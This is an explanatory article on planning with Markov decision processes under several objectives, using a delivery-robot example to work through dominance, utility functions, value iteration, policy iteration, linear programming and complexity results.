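# Planning under Uncertainty with Several Objectives: How Markov Decision Process Planners Choose, and Why Their Plans Are Hard to Inspect

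## What goes into such a planner, and what comes out?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice when actions have uncertain results. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of every possible result, and a number for how good or bad that result is. An MDP planner is a program that takes such a model as input and computes a rule for acting. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) lists robot control, elevators, power systems, water supplies and patient care among the uses of these models.

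A standard MDP scores each result with a single number, which does not suit many real decisions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam operator who stores water through winter and spring so that farmers downstream can irrigate later. A fuller lake is more likely to flood its shores, and the operator must also consider hydropower and navigation. A multi-objective MDP scores each result with a list of numbers, one for each objective, where an objective is one thing the user cares about.

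### The parts of the model

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a place called Start to a place called Goal, passing a Junction on the way. Its owner wants deliveries to be quick and wants the robot not to bump into things. The whole problem fits in four lines:

| State | Action | Minutes | Expected collisions | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | direct | 2 | 0.1 | reaches Junction with probability 0.8, otherwise ends up back at Start |
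| Start | detour | 5 | 0 | reaches Junction for certain |
| Junction | fast | 1 | 0.2 | reaches Goal for certain |
| Junction | slow | 3 | 0.05 | reaches Goal for certain |

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. The 2 minutes and 0.1 collisions count for every try at the direct route, including the tries that fail.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and the states here are Start, Junction and Goal. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. The *transition probability* T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, so T(Start, direct, Junction) is 0.8 and T(Start, direct, Start) is 0.2. The *reward vector* R(s, a, s′) lists what that step yields on each objective. Minutes and collisions are bad, so their rewards are negative, and one try at the direct route yields (−2, −0.1). It is easier to work with a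 *cost*, which is a reward with its sign reversed and which the planner makes as small as possible. Hayes and colleagues write the full model as ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, μ is a distribution over starting states (the robot always begins at Start) and γ is a discount factor, which weighs later rewards against earlier ones.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Under this assumption, a robot that has failed on the direct route four times has the same 0.8 chance on its fifth try. If a locked door caused the failures, the assumption is false and the plan will be bad. The modeller can fix this by including in the state whether the door is locked. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999, that the Markov property belongs to the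 model and not to the system it describes, so a modeller can usually restore it by adding information to the state. Similarly, a reward rule such as "no mail may wait more than ten minutes" fits the model only if the state records how long the mail has waited.

Every such addition multiplies the number of states. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot has five possible locations, the lab has five degrees of tidiness, and four yes-or-no facts describe the mail and coffee. That already makes 400 states. The basic model assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in, and planning is much harder when states are hidden.

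### Why a list of steps is not enough

Older AI planners returned a fixed sequence of steps, which Boutilier and colleagues call a straight-line plan. Such a plan is as good as any other if the starting state and the effects of every action are known with certainty, because checking the state along the way would then reveal nothing new.

A fixed list of actions works poorly for the delivery robot. The list "direct, fast" fails one time in five, because the robot is still at Start after the first step and "fast" is not available there. Adding a second "direct" helps in those runs but makes the list fail in the other 80 percent, when the robot is already at the Junction. The only lists that always work begin with the detour, and the quicker of them takes 6 minutes. A robot that checks where it is can try the direct route until it succeeds and then go fast, which takes 3.5 minutes on average.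 A list with branches ("if still at Start, try again") could describe this behaviour, but the branches would never end because the robot may fail any number of times.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot's policy has two lines, one for Start and one for Junction.

The mathematician Richard Bellman made the general argument early on, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). He first defined a policy as a sequence of decisions and considered the obvious method of listing all possible sequences and picking the best. He objected that this demands far too much information, since someone who knows what to do in the current state never needs to know the later decisions in advance. He thought either view would do when outcomes are certain, but called enumerating the sequences "virtually impossible" when outcomes are random.

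In the most general definition, a policy can base each action on the whole history of what the decision maker has seen and done. But Boutilier and colleagues note that if the state is visible and the rewards add up over time, a policy can do just as well using only the current state and the number of steps taken so far. For a single objective with discounted rewards and no end date, Roijers and colleagues state a stronger classical theorem, that at least one best policy always takes the same action in the same state, regardless of how many steps have passed and without choosing at random. That theorem does not carry over in full to several objectives, which causes some of the difficulties of multi-objective planning. For now it is enough to consider the robot's fixed policies, which repeat the same action on every visit to a state. There are four, because the robot has two choices at Start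 and two at the Junction.

### How long the counting goes on

To compare policies, one adds up their costs and must decide when to stop. In the robot's problem the adding stops at Goal, because the robot stays there and incurs no further cost. Nobody can say beforehand how many steps a delivery will take, and Boutilier and colleagues call such problems indefinite-horizon. The total cost is finite as long as the robot is certain to arrive eventually. It is certain to arrive on the direct route, since the chance of three failures in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, and the chance of failing forever is zero. A policy that could leave the robot circling forever would have an infinite expected time.

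Other problems have no end. A warehouse reorders stock year after year, and the total cost of any policy grows without limit, so total cost can't be used to compare policies. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a chosen factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward now, and a reward of one unit per step forever adds up to 10. There are two common justifications for discounting. The first is that money received earlier can earn interest. The second is that the process may break down at any step with probability 1 − γ, in which case the discounted sum equals the expected total up to the breakdown.

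Boutilier and colleagues advise checking that discounting suits the problem. It does not suit the delivery robot, because a discount of 0.9 per action would turn the average of 3.5 minutes into about 3.3, a figure that no one could check by timing the robot. For the robot, therefore, γ is 1 and the sum stops at Goal. Most theoretical work on several objectives uses the discounted form. Some problems instead have a fixed number of steps, and in others one compares the average reward per step.

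### Four policies, four value vectors

The *value vector* of a policy π is the expected total on each objective, starting from the initial state:

V^π = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors (or cost vectors) of successive steps. Working it out for the robot takes a few lines of algebra. Let t be the expected time to get from Start to the Junction by the direct route. The robot spends 2 minutes, and with probability 0.2 it is back where it began and faces the same expected time again:

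t = 2 + 0.2 t, so t = 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 minutes.

The expected collisions c follow in the same way:

c = 0.1 + 0.2 c, so c = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.

The direct route takes 1.25 tries on average. From the Junction onward, nothing can go wrong with the route, so the only thing left to add is the cost of going fast or slow.

| Policy | At Start | At Junction | Minutes | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
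| direct-fast | 2.5, 0.125 | 1, 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.325 |
| direct-slow | 2.5, 0.125 | 3, 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.175 |
| detour-fast | 5, 0 | 1, 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| detour-slow | 5, 0 | 3, 0.05 | 8 | 0.05 |

These figures are averages, so a single delivery may not match them. Under direct-fast, the average time is 3.5 minutes, but 80 percent of runs take 3 minutes, 16 percent take 5, and the remaining 4 percent take 7 or more. An average of 0.325 collisions per delivery means about 325 collisions in a thousand deliveries.

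Direct-slow is half a minute quicker than detour-fast and has fewer collisions, 0.175 against 0.2. Anyone who wants to save time and avoid collisions will prefer it, however they weigh the two. Direct-slow therefore *dominates* detour-fast. Roijers and colleagues say that one policy dominates another when its value is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one.

This result is not visible at either decision point alone. At Start, the detour is slower but safer than the direct route, and at the Junction, fast is quicker but riskier than slow. Each choice is a fair trade, but combining the detour with fast is a bad policy because avoiding a collision takes more time at Start than at the Junction. The detour adds 2.5 minutes on average and avoids 0.125 collisions, which is 20 minutes per collision avoided. Going slow at the Junction adds 2 minutes and avoids 0.15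 collisions, or about 13 minutes per collision avoided. A person planning the trip one leg at a time could easily choose the detour and then fast, and would have to compare whole policies to catch the mistake.

The four policies make six pairs, and dominance ranks only one of them. In each of the other five, one policy is quicker and the other has fewer collisions. Vectors, unlike ordinary numbers, are only partially ordered, and as Roijers and colleagues put it, one cannot tell which values are optimal without further information about priorities.

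### From a vector to a choice

That further information is a *utility function*, which turns a vector of results into one number for how good the results are for the user. (Roijers and colleagues call it a scalarisation function.) Suppose the owner considers one collision as bad as ten lost minutes. Then direct-fast totals the equivalent of 3.5 + 3.25 = 6.75 minutes and the others total 7.25, 8 and 8.5, so direct-fast is best. Another owner who weighs collisions against time differently could rightly choose a different policy, though never detour-fast.

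The older approach to planning does not use utility. It gives the program a goal and counts any plan that reaches it as a success. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, reviewed the papers of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996. Of the 67 that reported a planning algorithm and defined success clearly, 55 used this all-or-nothing standard. It cannot distinguish between the delivery robot's four policies, because all of them reach Goal with probability 1. A program that maximises the chance of success might therefore return the dominated one.

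The decision-theoretic alternative assigns a utility U(c) to every complete course of events c and ranks a plan P by its expected utility:

EU(P) = Σ U(c) · P(c | P), summed over all c.

Haddawy and Hanks showed that maximising the probability of the goal is equivalent to maximising expected utility only when utility takes two values, a high one for success and a low one for failure. Lateness, fuel use and half-finished errands then make no difference to a plan's utility. A full utility function can express all of these, as well as an attitude to risk, such as a preference for a dependable plan over one that usually does very well but occasionally ends in disaster.

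Haddawy and Hanks still saw value in goals, because a goal gives a program something to work backwards from. With an arbitrary utility function, the program may only be able to build complete plans and compare them in pairs, with no hint about how to improve one. As a compromise, they proposed goals that allow for deadlines, partial success and the cost of resources.

Haddawy and Hanks apply utility to each possible course of events and then average the results, whereas with a value vector the averaging comes first and utility is applied to the averages. The order makes no difference if utility is a weighted sum, as it is for the owner who equates a collision with ten minutes. Otherwise, it can change which policy is best.

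### Where the numbers come from

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the probabilities and costs. Roijers and colleagues distinguish planning, in which the program has the model from the start, from learning, in which it has no model and must interact with the world to find out. Learning by trial is usually called reinforcement learning. A learning robot would discover that "fast" causes 0.2 collisions per trip by going fast and colliding with things. A planner can compare the four policies before the robot moves, but its comparison will be wrong if the 0.2 is wrong.

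The field began with people who had such numbers or could get them. Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) uses the example of a machine that wears out as it produces items. The state records how many items the machine has made since each possible source of trouble was last examined, and the decision is whether to carry on, inspect or replace parts. Ronald Howard (2002) recalls coming to the subject through the catalogues of the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck. His model had about 50 states, which a customer could move between each season, and the reward was the profit on sales less the cost of the catalogues. The transition probabilities came from the company's mail-addressing machine, without which, he writes, the approach would not have been feasible. The best policy gave up some immediate profit in return for more profit from customers' later states, and the predicted gain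 of a few percent was worth several million dollars a year. The work led him to a new solution method, which he published in a 1960 book with artificial examples because the Sears data were confidential.

Bellman's machine and Howard's catalogues both involved several kinds of cost, all measured in money. Vector rewards came later. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, cite a 1980 paper by Furukawa among the early work, but the usual reference is Douglas J. White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). White extended Bellman's equations from single numbers to sets of undominated vectors, and other researchers built on his equations for four decades. Then Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, showed that they can fail under White's own assumptions.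 His small counterexample has two states, two actions and three successive decisions. A search through all 64 policies finds six undominated value vectors. White's equations return thirteen, and no policy of the kind White considered attains the extra seven. The equations select a best continuation separately for each possible next state. To follow such a combination, the decision maker would have to remember which state occurred several steps earlier, and a policy that ignores past states cannot do this. The problem doesn't arise with a single objective, because one continuation from each state is at least as good as all the others.

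## How does the planner find the best plan?

Suppose the robot's owner counts one collision as 15 minutes. Each action then has a single cost in minutes. Each try at the direct route comes to 2 + 0.1 × 15 = 3.5, and the detour comes to 5. At the Junction, fast comes to 1 + 3 = 4 and slow comes to 3 + 0.75 = 3.75.

With only four policies, the planner can compute every total and pick the smallest. The totals are 8.125 for direct-slow, 8.375 for direct-fast, 8.75 for detour-slow and 9 for detour-fast. Direct-slow is best because each collision counts as 15 minutes, and going slow adds only 13 minutes per collision avoided, while the detour adds 20.

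Adding up the total for every policy is impractical for larger problems. If the 400-state office robot had just two actions in each state, it would have 2⁴⁰⁰ policies, a number with 121 digits. The three standard methods (value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming) find a best policy without checking every one, and all rely on the same equation.

### The Bellman equation

Let V*(s) be the lowest expected cost of getting from state s to Goal. Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give the equation in the form that suits the robot, with costs, a goal and no discounting:

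V*(Goal) = 0

V*(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ], for every other state s

C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The quantity in brackets, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected cost of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best achievable cost from a state is the smallest Q(s, a) among the available actions.

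It holds for two reasons. First, costs add up, so the cost of a whole run is the cost of the first action plus the cost of the rest. Second, because of the Markov assumption, the best way to continue from the Junction is the same however the robot got there. If a plan continued from the Junction at a cost higher than V*(Junction), replacing that continuation with the lower-cost one would improve the whole plan. A best plan therefore consists of a first action followed by best continuations. Roijers and colleagues stress that the argument works only if returns add up, which some ways of combining several objectives prevent.

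For the robot, the equation becomes two lines:

V*(Junction) = min(4, 3.75) = 3.75

V*(Start) = min(3.5 + 0.8 V*(Junction) + 0.2 V*(Start), 5 + V*(Junction))

V*(Start) appears on both sides of the second line because the direct route can lead back to Start. If direct is the better action, then 0.8 V*(Start) = 6.5, so V*(Start) = 8.125. The detour would cost 8.75, so direct is better. In a large problem, the values of thousands of states can depend on one another in this way, and each "min" stands for a choice the planner still has to make.

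Schmalz and Trevizan make two standard assumptions: at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty, and every policy that might never reach it has infinite expected cost. Without the second assumption, the robot could have an extra action at the Junction, "wait", that costs nothing and changes nothing. The line for the Junction would then become V(Junction) = min(4, 3.75, V(Junction)). Every number up to 3.75 satisfies this equation, so it no longer determines the answer, and a planner that used zero would leave the robot waiting forever. Schmalz and Trevizan rule this out by requiring every action to cost something.

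With discounting, the factor γ multiplies V*(s′), and the equation has exactly one solution even if the process never ends.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with a guess for every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and takes the results as the next guesses. Starting from zero, the robot's numbers develop as follows:

| Round | Start | Junction | Shortfall at Start |
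| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.125 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.625 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 3.75 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 7.94 | 3.75 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 8.088 | 3.75 | 0.037 |

In round 1 all future costs are still zero, so each state gets the cost of its cheapest action. In round 2 the direct route comes to 3.5 + 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 7.2, against 8.75 for the detour. In later rounds the cost at Start approaches 8.125 without ever reaching it. Each round shrinks the remaining gap to a fifth of its previous size, because the robot lands back at Start one time in five.

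When the guesses start at zero, the number in round k is the lowest expected cost of the next k actions, not counting anything after them, so the estimates approach the true cost from below.

To get a policy, the planner picks the action with the smallest current estimate of Q(s, a) in each state. This is the *greedy policy* for those estimates. In the robot's case, the greedy policy is direct-slow from the first round, long before the values are accurate. A planner can often stop well before the estimates converge, provided it has some way to check that the policy is good enough.

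The order of the updates also matters. If the program updates the Junction first and immediately uses the new value, the estimates for Start are 6.5, 7.8, 8.06 and 8.112, so every round ends closer to the answer for the same amount of arithmetic.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Howard developed from the Sears catalogue problem, keeps a complete policy at all times and alternates between two steps. First, the planner computes the exact cost of following the current policy from every state. Then it uses those costs to look for an action in each state that would have a lower cost than the current one.

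Start with the worst policy, detour-fast. Its cost is 4 from the Junction and 5 + 4 = 9 from Start. Now compare the alternatives:

- At the Junction, slow costs 3.75 against 4, so the planner switches to slow.
- At Start, direct costs 3.5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.5 against 9, so it switches to direct.

The new policy is direct-slow. Its cost from the Junction is 3.75, so the program solves V(Start) = 3.5 + 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 V(Start) and gets 8.125. It then checks the alternatives again. Switching to the detour would raise the cost from Start to 8.75, and switching to fast would raise the cost from the Junction to 4, so the program keeps the policy and stops. A policy that no single switch can improve satisfies the Bellman equation and is therefore optimal.

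The 8.5 is the cost of trying the direct route once and then going back to the old policy. If deviating once from the old policy lowers the cost, deviating on every visit lowers it at least as much, so the new policy is never worse than the old one. Here the new policy's cost is well below 8.5, because the robot goes direct every time and the cost from the Junction has fallen too. There are finitely many policies, and each round with a real improvement lowers the cost somewhere, so the method never returns to an earlier policy and must eventually stop. Without discounting, the first policy must be certain to reach the goal, since otherwise some of the costs in the first step are infinite.

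In Howard's version, every state switches at once. Dantzig's rule, which comes from the simplex method for linear programmes, changes only the state where switching saves most, then evaluates again. From detour-fast, switching at Start saves 0.5 and switching at the Junction saves 0.25, so Dantzig's rule moves first to direct-fast, whose cost is 8.375, and then to direct-slow. It needs one more evaluation than Howard's version here, but in some problems it is far quicker.

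### The linear programme

A linear programme asks for the numbers that minimise a weighted sum, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. To turn planning into one, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s during a delivery. The full list of these numbers is the *occupation measure* of a policy. The total cost is each action's cost times the number of times the robot takes it, so the planner has to minimise

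3.5 x(Start, direct) + 5 x(Start, detour) + 4 x(Junction, fast) + 3.75 x(Junction, slow).

The numbers must also be possible for a real robot. It leaves each state as often as it arrives there, which gives one *flow constraint* per state:

x(Start, direct) + x(Start, detour) = 1 + 0.2 x(Start, direct)

x(Junction, fast) + x(Junction, slow) = 0.8 x(Start, direct) + x(Start, detour)

The 1 in the first line is the beginning of the delivery, and the term next to it counts the failures that put the robot back at Start. No x may be negative. For any MDP with a goal, the constraint for each non-goal state s′ is

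Σ x(s′, a) over all a = μ(s′) + Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s, a) over all s and a,

where μ(s′) is the probability of beginning in s′. With discounting, γ multiplies the last sum.

The best solution is x(Start, direct) = 1.25 and x(Junction, slow) = 1, with the other two variables at zero. Its cost is 1.25 × 3.5 + 3.75 = 8.125, the same as before. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. Here, the robot always takes direct from Start and slow from the Junction. If the sum for a state is zero, the robot never reaches that state, so its action there doesn't affect this delivery.

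Other solutions of the constraints describe policies that choose at random. For example, setting x(Start, direct) to 0.625 and x(Start, detour) to 0.5 satisfies the first line and describes a robot that goes direct with probability 5/9 each time it is at Start. If the robot chooses slow at the Junction, this policy's cost is 8.4375, halfway between the costs of direct-slow and detour-slow. Mixing can't beat the better of the two policies when there is only one number to minimise.

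We can also use the occupation measure to calculate the total for each objective. To get the total minutes for direct-slow, we multiply each x by the minutes its action takes and add the results. Doing the same with collisions gives the second total, and the two together are the plan's value vector. Because both totals are weighted sums of the x's, we can limit collisions by adding one constraint to the programme.

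A second linear programme has the values of the states as its unknowns. Schmalz and Trevizan write it as maximising V(Start) on condition that V(s) is no larger than Q(s, a) for any action a. Maximising this cost gives the true value because any values that meet the conditions are too low or exactly right. For the robot, the solution is again 8.125 and 3.75. The conditions hold with equality for direct and slow, which are the best actions. For the other two actions, Q(s, a) is larger than V(s), by 0.625 for the detour and 0.25 for fast. Each difference is how much the robot would lose by taking that action once and then acting optimally.

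### What a planner can promise if it stops early

With a discount factor γ, value iteration can bound its remaining error. Let δ be the largest change in any state's value during the last round. The next round can change the values by at most γδ, the one after by at most γ²δ, and so on, so all the remaining changes add up to at most γδ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a last change of 0.01, the values are within 0.09 of the true values. The greedy policy's cost exceeds the best policy's by at most twice this bound, because the planner may have underestimated the cost of the action it chose and overestimated the cost of the one it rejected. With γ = 0.99, the same last change gives much weaker bounds of 0.99 for the values and 1.98 for the policy.

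No such formula applies without discounting. Schmalz and Trevizan describe the usual practice, which is to stop when another round would change no state's estimate by more than a small number, such as 0.01. Suppose the robot is in front of an automatic door. Each time the robot checks, the door opens with probability 0.001, and each check takes 0.01 minutes. Going round the building takes 5 minutes. Waiting takes a thousand checks on average, or 10 minutes, so the robot should go round.

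Value iteration from zero gives 0.01 in the first round and 0.01999 in the second. The program stops there because the change is already below 0.01. It estimates that waiting costs about a second, so the robot waits, and on average takes twice as long as it should. The change per round was tiny, but there were a thousand more such changes to come. In general, the error can be as large as the last change multiplied by the expected number of steps to the goal. A stricter threshold of 0.001 would have given the right answer here, but we can't tell which threshold is strict enough without knowing how long the robot will take.

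*Interval iteration* fixes this by running value iteration twice, once from values that are certainly too low and once from values that are certainly too high. The true values lie between the two sets of estimates, and the program stops when the gap is small. For the delivery robot, the costs of detour-fast, 9 and 4, can serve as the high starting values. The upper estimates for Start over the first four rounds are then 8.5, 8.2, 8.14 and 8.128, and after the fourth round the best cost must lie between 8.088 and 8.128. At the door, the upper estimate is 5 from the beginning, and the lower one takes about 690 rounds to catch up with it, so the program is slow but does not stop with the wrong answer.

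With two bounds, the planner can also rule out actions permanently. After one round of the robot's problem, the direct route costs at most 8.2 and the detour at least 8.75, so the planner can discard the detour. High starting values are hard to find, and Schmalz and Trevizan know of no efficient method that supplies them for every kind of planning problem. The method also needs the kind of precaution that rules out free waiting, since a loop without cost can prevent the two sequences from converging to the same value.

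*Sound value iteration* computes its bounds as it runs, from the cost so far and the probability that the robot has not yet arrived. For the policy of waiting at the door, the cost of the first two checks is 0.01999, and the probability that the door is still shut is 0.998001. If it is still shut, the robot faces the original problem again, so V = 0.01999 + 0.998001 V, which gives V = 10 after only two rounds. With many states, the ratio of cost to arrival probability differs from state to state, and its largest and smallest values bound the remaining costs. PRISM and Storm are model checkers, programs that compute probabilities and expected costs for an MDP. PRISM offers interval iteration, and Storm offers both methods.

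Policy iteration is easier to interrupt because every stage produces a complete policy and its exact cost, and the next policy will be no worse. Policy iteration does not show how far that cost is from the best possible one, but a lower bound from value iteration can limit how large the difference could be.

### Choosing between the methods

Each round of value iteration takes little computation, because for each state and action the program uses only the states that can come next. It also needs little memory beyond one number per state. This makes value iteration the natural choice for large problems in which each action leads to only a few states, and most search methods that avoid listing all the states build on it. It progresses slowly when γ is near 1 or when the robot can be stuck for a long time. Each further decimal digit of accuracy takes at most about 22 rounds with γ = 0.9, but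 can take about 230 with γ = 0.99.

Policy iteration takes more computation per round because it solves a system of equations with one unknown for each state. Standard elimination takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states makes a round eight times as long. But the number of rounds is usually small, and the final answer is exact apart from rounding error. A common compromise, modified policy iteration, replaces solving the equations exactly with a few passes of updates under the current policy.

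Linear programming is rarely the fastest way to solve an ordinary MDP. People use it to add conditions that the other two methods can't handle, such as the limit on collisions, or to hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. The two linear programmes together can also prove that a policy is optimal. If a solution to one achieves a cost of 8.125 and a solution to the other shows that no policy can cost less, anyone can check both without trusting the planner.

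### How the running time grows

An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of operations in a *weakly polynomial* algorithm for a numerical problem may grow with the number of digits needed to write the data down. In a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, it may depend only on how many numbers there are. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, also require that the numbers produced along the way not become too long to store.

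Value iteration is not strongly polynomial, because the number of rounds it needs can grow without limit even when the number of states and actions is fixed. In the door example, if going round took 9.99 minutes, just under the 10 minutes of waiting, the greedy policy would take about 6,900 rounds to become the right one. At 9.9999 minutes it would take about 11,500, and adding more nines would keep raising the count. A fixed discount does not help, because the arithmetic would be identical if the door never opened and the planner used a discount factor of 0.999.

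Linear programming gave the first general guarantee that finite MDPs can be solved in weakly polynomial time. A planner can write any finite MDP as a linear programme, with one unknown for each pair of state and action, and then solve it with a polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Dadush and colleagues credit the first such algorithms to Khachiyan in 1979 and Karmarkar in 1984.

A strongly polynomial guarantee came later, and at first only for a fixed discount factor. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, trace it to an interior-point method that Ye published in 2005. Ye in 2011 and Scherrer in 2016 then proved similar bounds for policy iteration. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) extends the result to problems where each transition probability is known only to within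 a margin and the planner optimizes for the worst case.

These bounds get worse as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The bound for policy iteration depends on 1/(1 − γ), as Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) note in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. The discounted method can solve problems about long-run averages if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but Lu and colleagues cite a proof by Boros and others that it may have to be exponentially close, even when there is one decision maker and only one position where chance plays a part.

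One of the best-known open questions in optimisation was whether linear programming in general has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Work in the years before 2026 had shown that one large family of interior-point methods, those that follow a central path through the feasible region, could not provide such an algorithm. On October 20, 2026, Dadush and colleagues still described the question as open. On November 24, OpenAI published an AI-generated paper with a strongly polynomial algorithm. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) discusses this result along with several others. Because MDPs are linear programmes of modest size, the result covers them whatever the discount factor, including goal-reaching problems like the robot's. It concerns how the work grows in the worst case, so the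 algorithm could still be slower in practice than the ones planners already use.

Howard's policy iteration, by contrast, can take exponentially many rounds. Fearnley showed this in 2010 for MDPs with chance events and long-run average rewards, and Hollanders and others did the same for discounted rewards in 2012. The question remained open for *deterministic* MDPs, in which every action has only one possible result, until Zhong and Ye showed in September 2026 that the method can take exponentially many rounds on these too. They built deterministic problems with at most two actions per state on which the policies run through the binary numbers in order. In their simplest version, each extra binary digit adds 118 states and doubles the length of the count, so a problem with about 2,400 states can take a million rounds.

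Post and Ye proved in 2015 that Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial on the same deterministic problems. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to coordination. Howard's version chooses the best switch for each state as if the others would stay the same, while Dantzig's rule makes one switch and recalculates before the next. The bad cases are extremely artificial. In the 2,400-state problem, the discount factor differs from 1 only after more than 1,400 decimal places, which no one would use in practice. Policy iteration therefore can't be guaranteed to be quick every time, but the result gives little reason to stop using it.

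The simplex method solves a linear programme by moving along edges from one corner of the feasible region to the next. OpenAI's November release also included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short route between any two corners always exists. Huiberts concludes that no simplex method that visits only exact corners can be polynomial for all linear programmes. She considers the practical relevance limited, partly because real simplex programs do not keep to exact corners. This obstacle does not arise for MDPs. The corners of their linear programme are policies without randomness, and any policy can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, so a short route always exists, even if a given rule fails to find it.

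All these running times are in terms of the number of states. A model with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, too many for a planner on modest hardware to go through even once per round in reasonable time.

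## How does it cope with problems too large to enumerate?

Suppose the delivery robot also collects parcels from 30 offices, each of which may or may not have a parcel waiting. Storing one eight-byte number for each of the billion or so combinations takes 8.6 gigabytes. With 40 offices, it takes nearly nine terabytes. A planner for problems of this size needs a compact way to write down the model and a way to choose good actions without computing a value for every state.

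### Writing the model down

A full table of transition probabilities for one action would have a billion rows and a billion columns. A *factored* model instead describes the state by separate variables and gives rules for how they change. The survey *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) points out that a typical action changes only a few variables, so the rules can leave out everything that stays the same. Here is the original robot in the input language of the model checker PRISM:

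```
mdp
module robot
  place : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 Start, 1 Junction, 2 Goal
  [direct] place=0 -> 0.8:(place'=1) + 0.2:(place'=0);
  [detour] place=0 -> (place'=1);
  [fast]   place=1 -> (place'=2);
  [slow]   place=1 -> (place'=2);
endmodule

rewards "minutes"
  [direct] true : 2;
  [detour] true : 5;
  [fast]   true : 1;
  [slow]   true : 3;
endrewards
```

Each rule in the module gives an action's name, the condition for taking it, and its possible results with their probabilities. A prime marks a variable's new value. The query `R{"minutes"}min=? [ F place=2 ]` computes the lowest expected time to Goal, which is 3.5 minutes. Counting collisions as well would require a second block of rewards. Adding an office takes one line to declare its variable and a line or two for the actions that change it, so a model with billions of states can fit on a page or two.

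Planning researchers mostly use two other languages, PPDDL and RDDL. In *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005), Younes, Littman and colleagues describe PPDDL, which they created for the 2004 contest. It adds probabilities to PDDL, the standard language for planning problems in which the outcome of every action is certain. RDDL replaced PPDDL in the competition in 2011. A PPDDL model lists the effects of each action, while an RDDL model gives a formula for the next value of each variable. In both languages, a single rule can cover all 30 offices.

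Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024), in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, explain that PPDDL allows only one action per step and only randomness that an action causes. RDDL also allows simultaneous actions and events that no action causes, such as a new parcel arriving. *Transfer of Deep Reactive Policies for MDP Planning* (2018) notes that translating from RDDL to PPDDL can make the number of actions grow exponentially. If an operator can restart any combination of ten computers in one step, RDDL needs ten yes-or-no actions, but PPDDL needs a separate action for each of the 1,024 combinations.

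A short description makes planning easier only when the planner can exploit its regularity. If the remaining cost depends only on how many parcels are waiting, the billion states have just 31 distinct values. A decision diagram, which merges cases that lead to the same result, can then store every state's value in about 500 nodes. If every office is at a different distance, there may be millions of distinct values, and the diagram saves much less space.

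### Searching from the starting state

The robot begins at Start, and a good policy usually leads it through a small part of the state space. *Heuristic search* tries to compute values only there. It relies on a quick estimate H(s) of the cost from each state to the goal. The estimate is *admissible* if it is never too high:

H(s) ≤ V*(s) for every state s.

One way to get an admissible estimate is to assume that every action has its best possible result. With a collision again counting as 15 minutes, the direct route has a cost of 3.5 per try, and going slow at the Junction has a cost of 3.75. If the direct route always worked, the total from Start would be 7.25, below the true 8.125. Zero is also admissible when costs can't be negative, but it doesn't help guide the search.

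The robot now has a third action at Start. It can leave by a service door and reach a Yard in 2 minutes. The Yard opens onto a campus with a million more states. Dividing the distance from the Yard to Goal by the robot's top speed gives an admissible estimate of 9 minutes.

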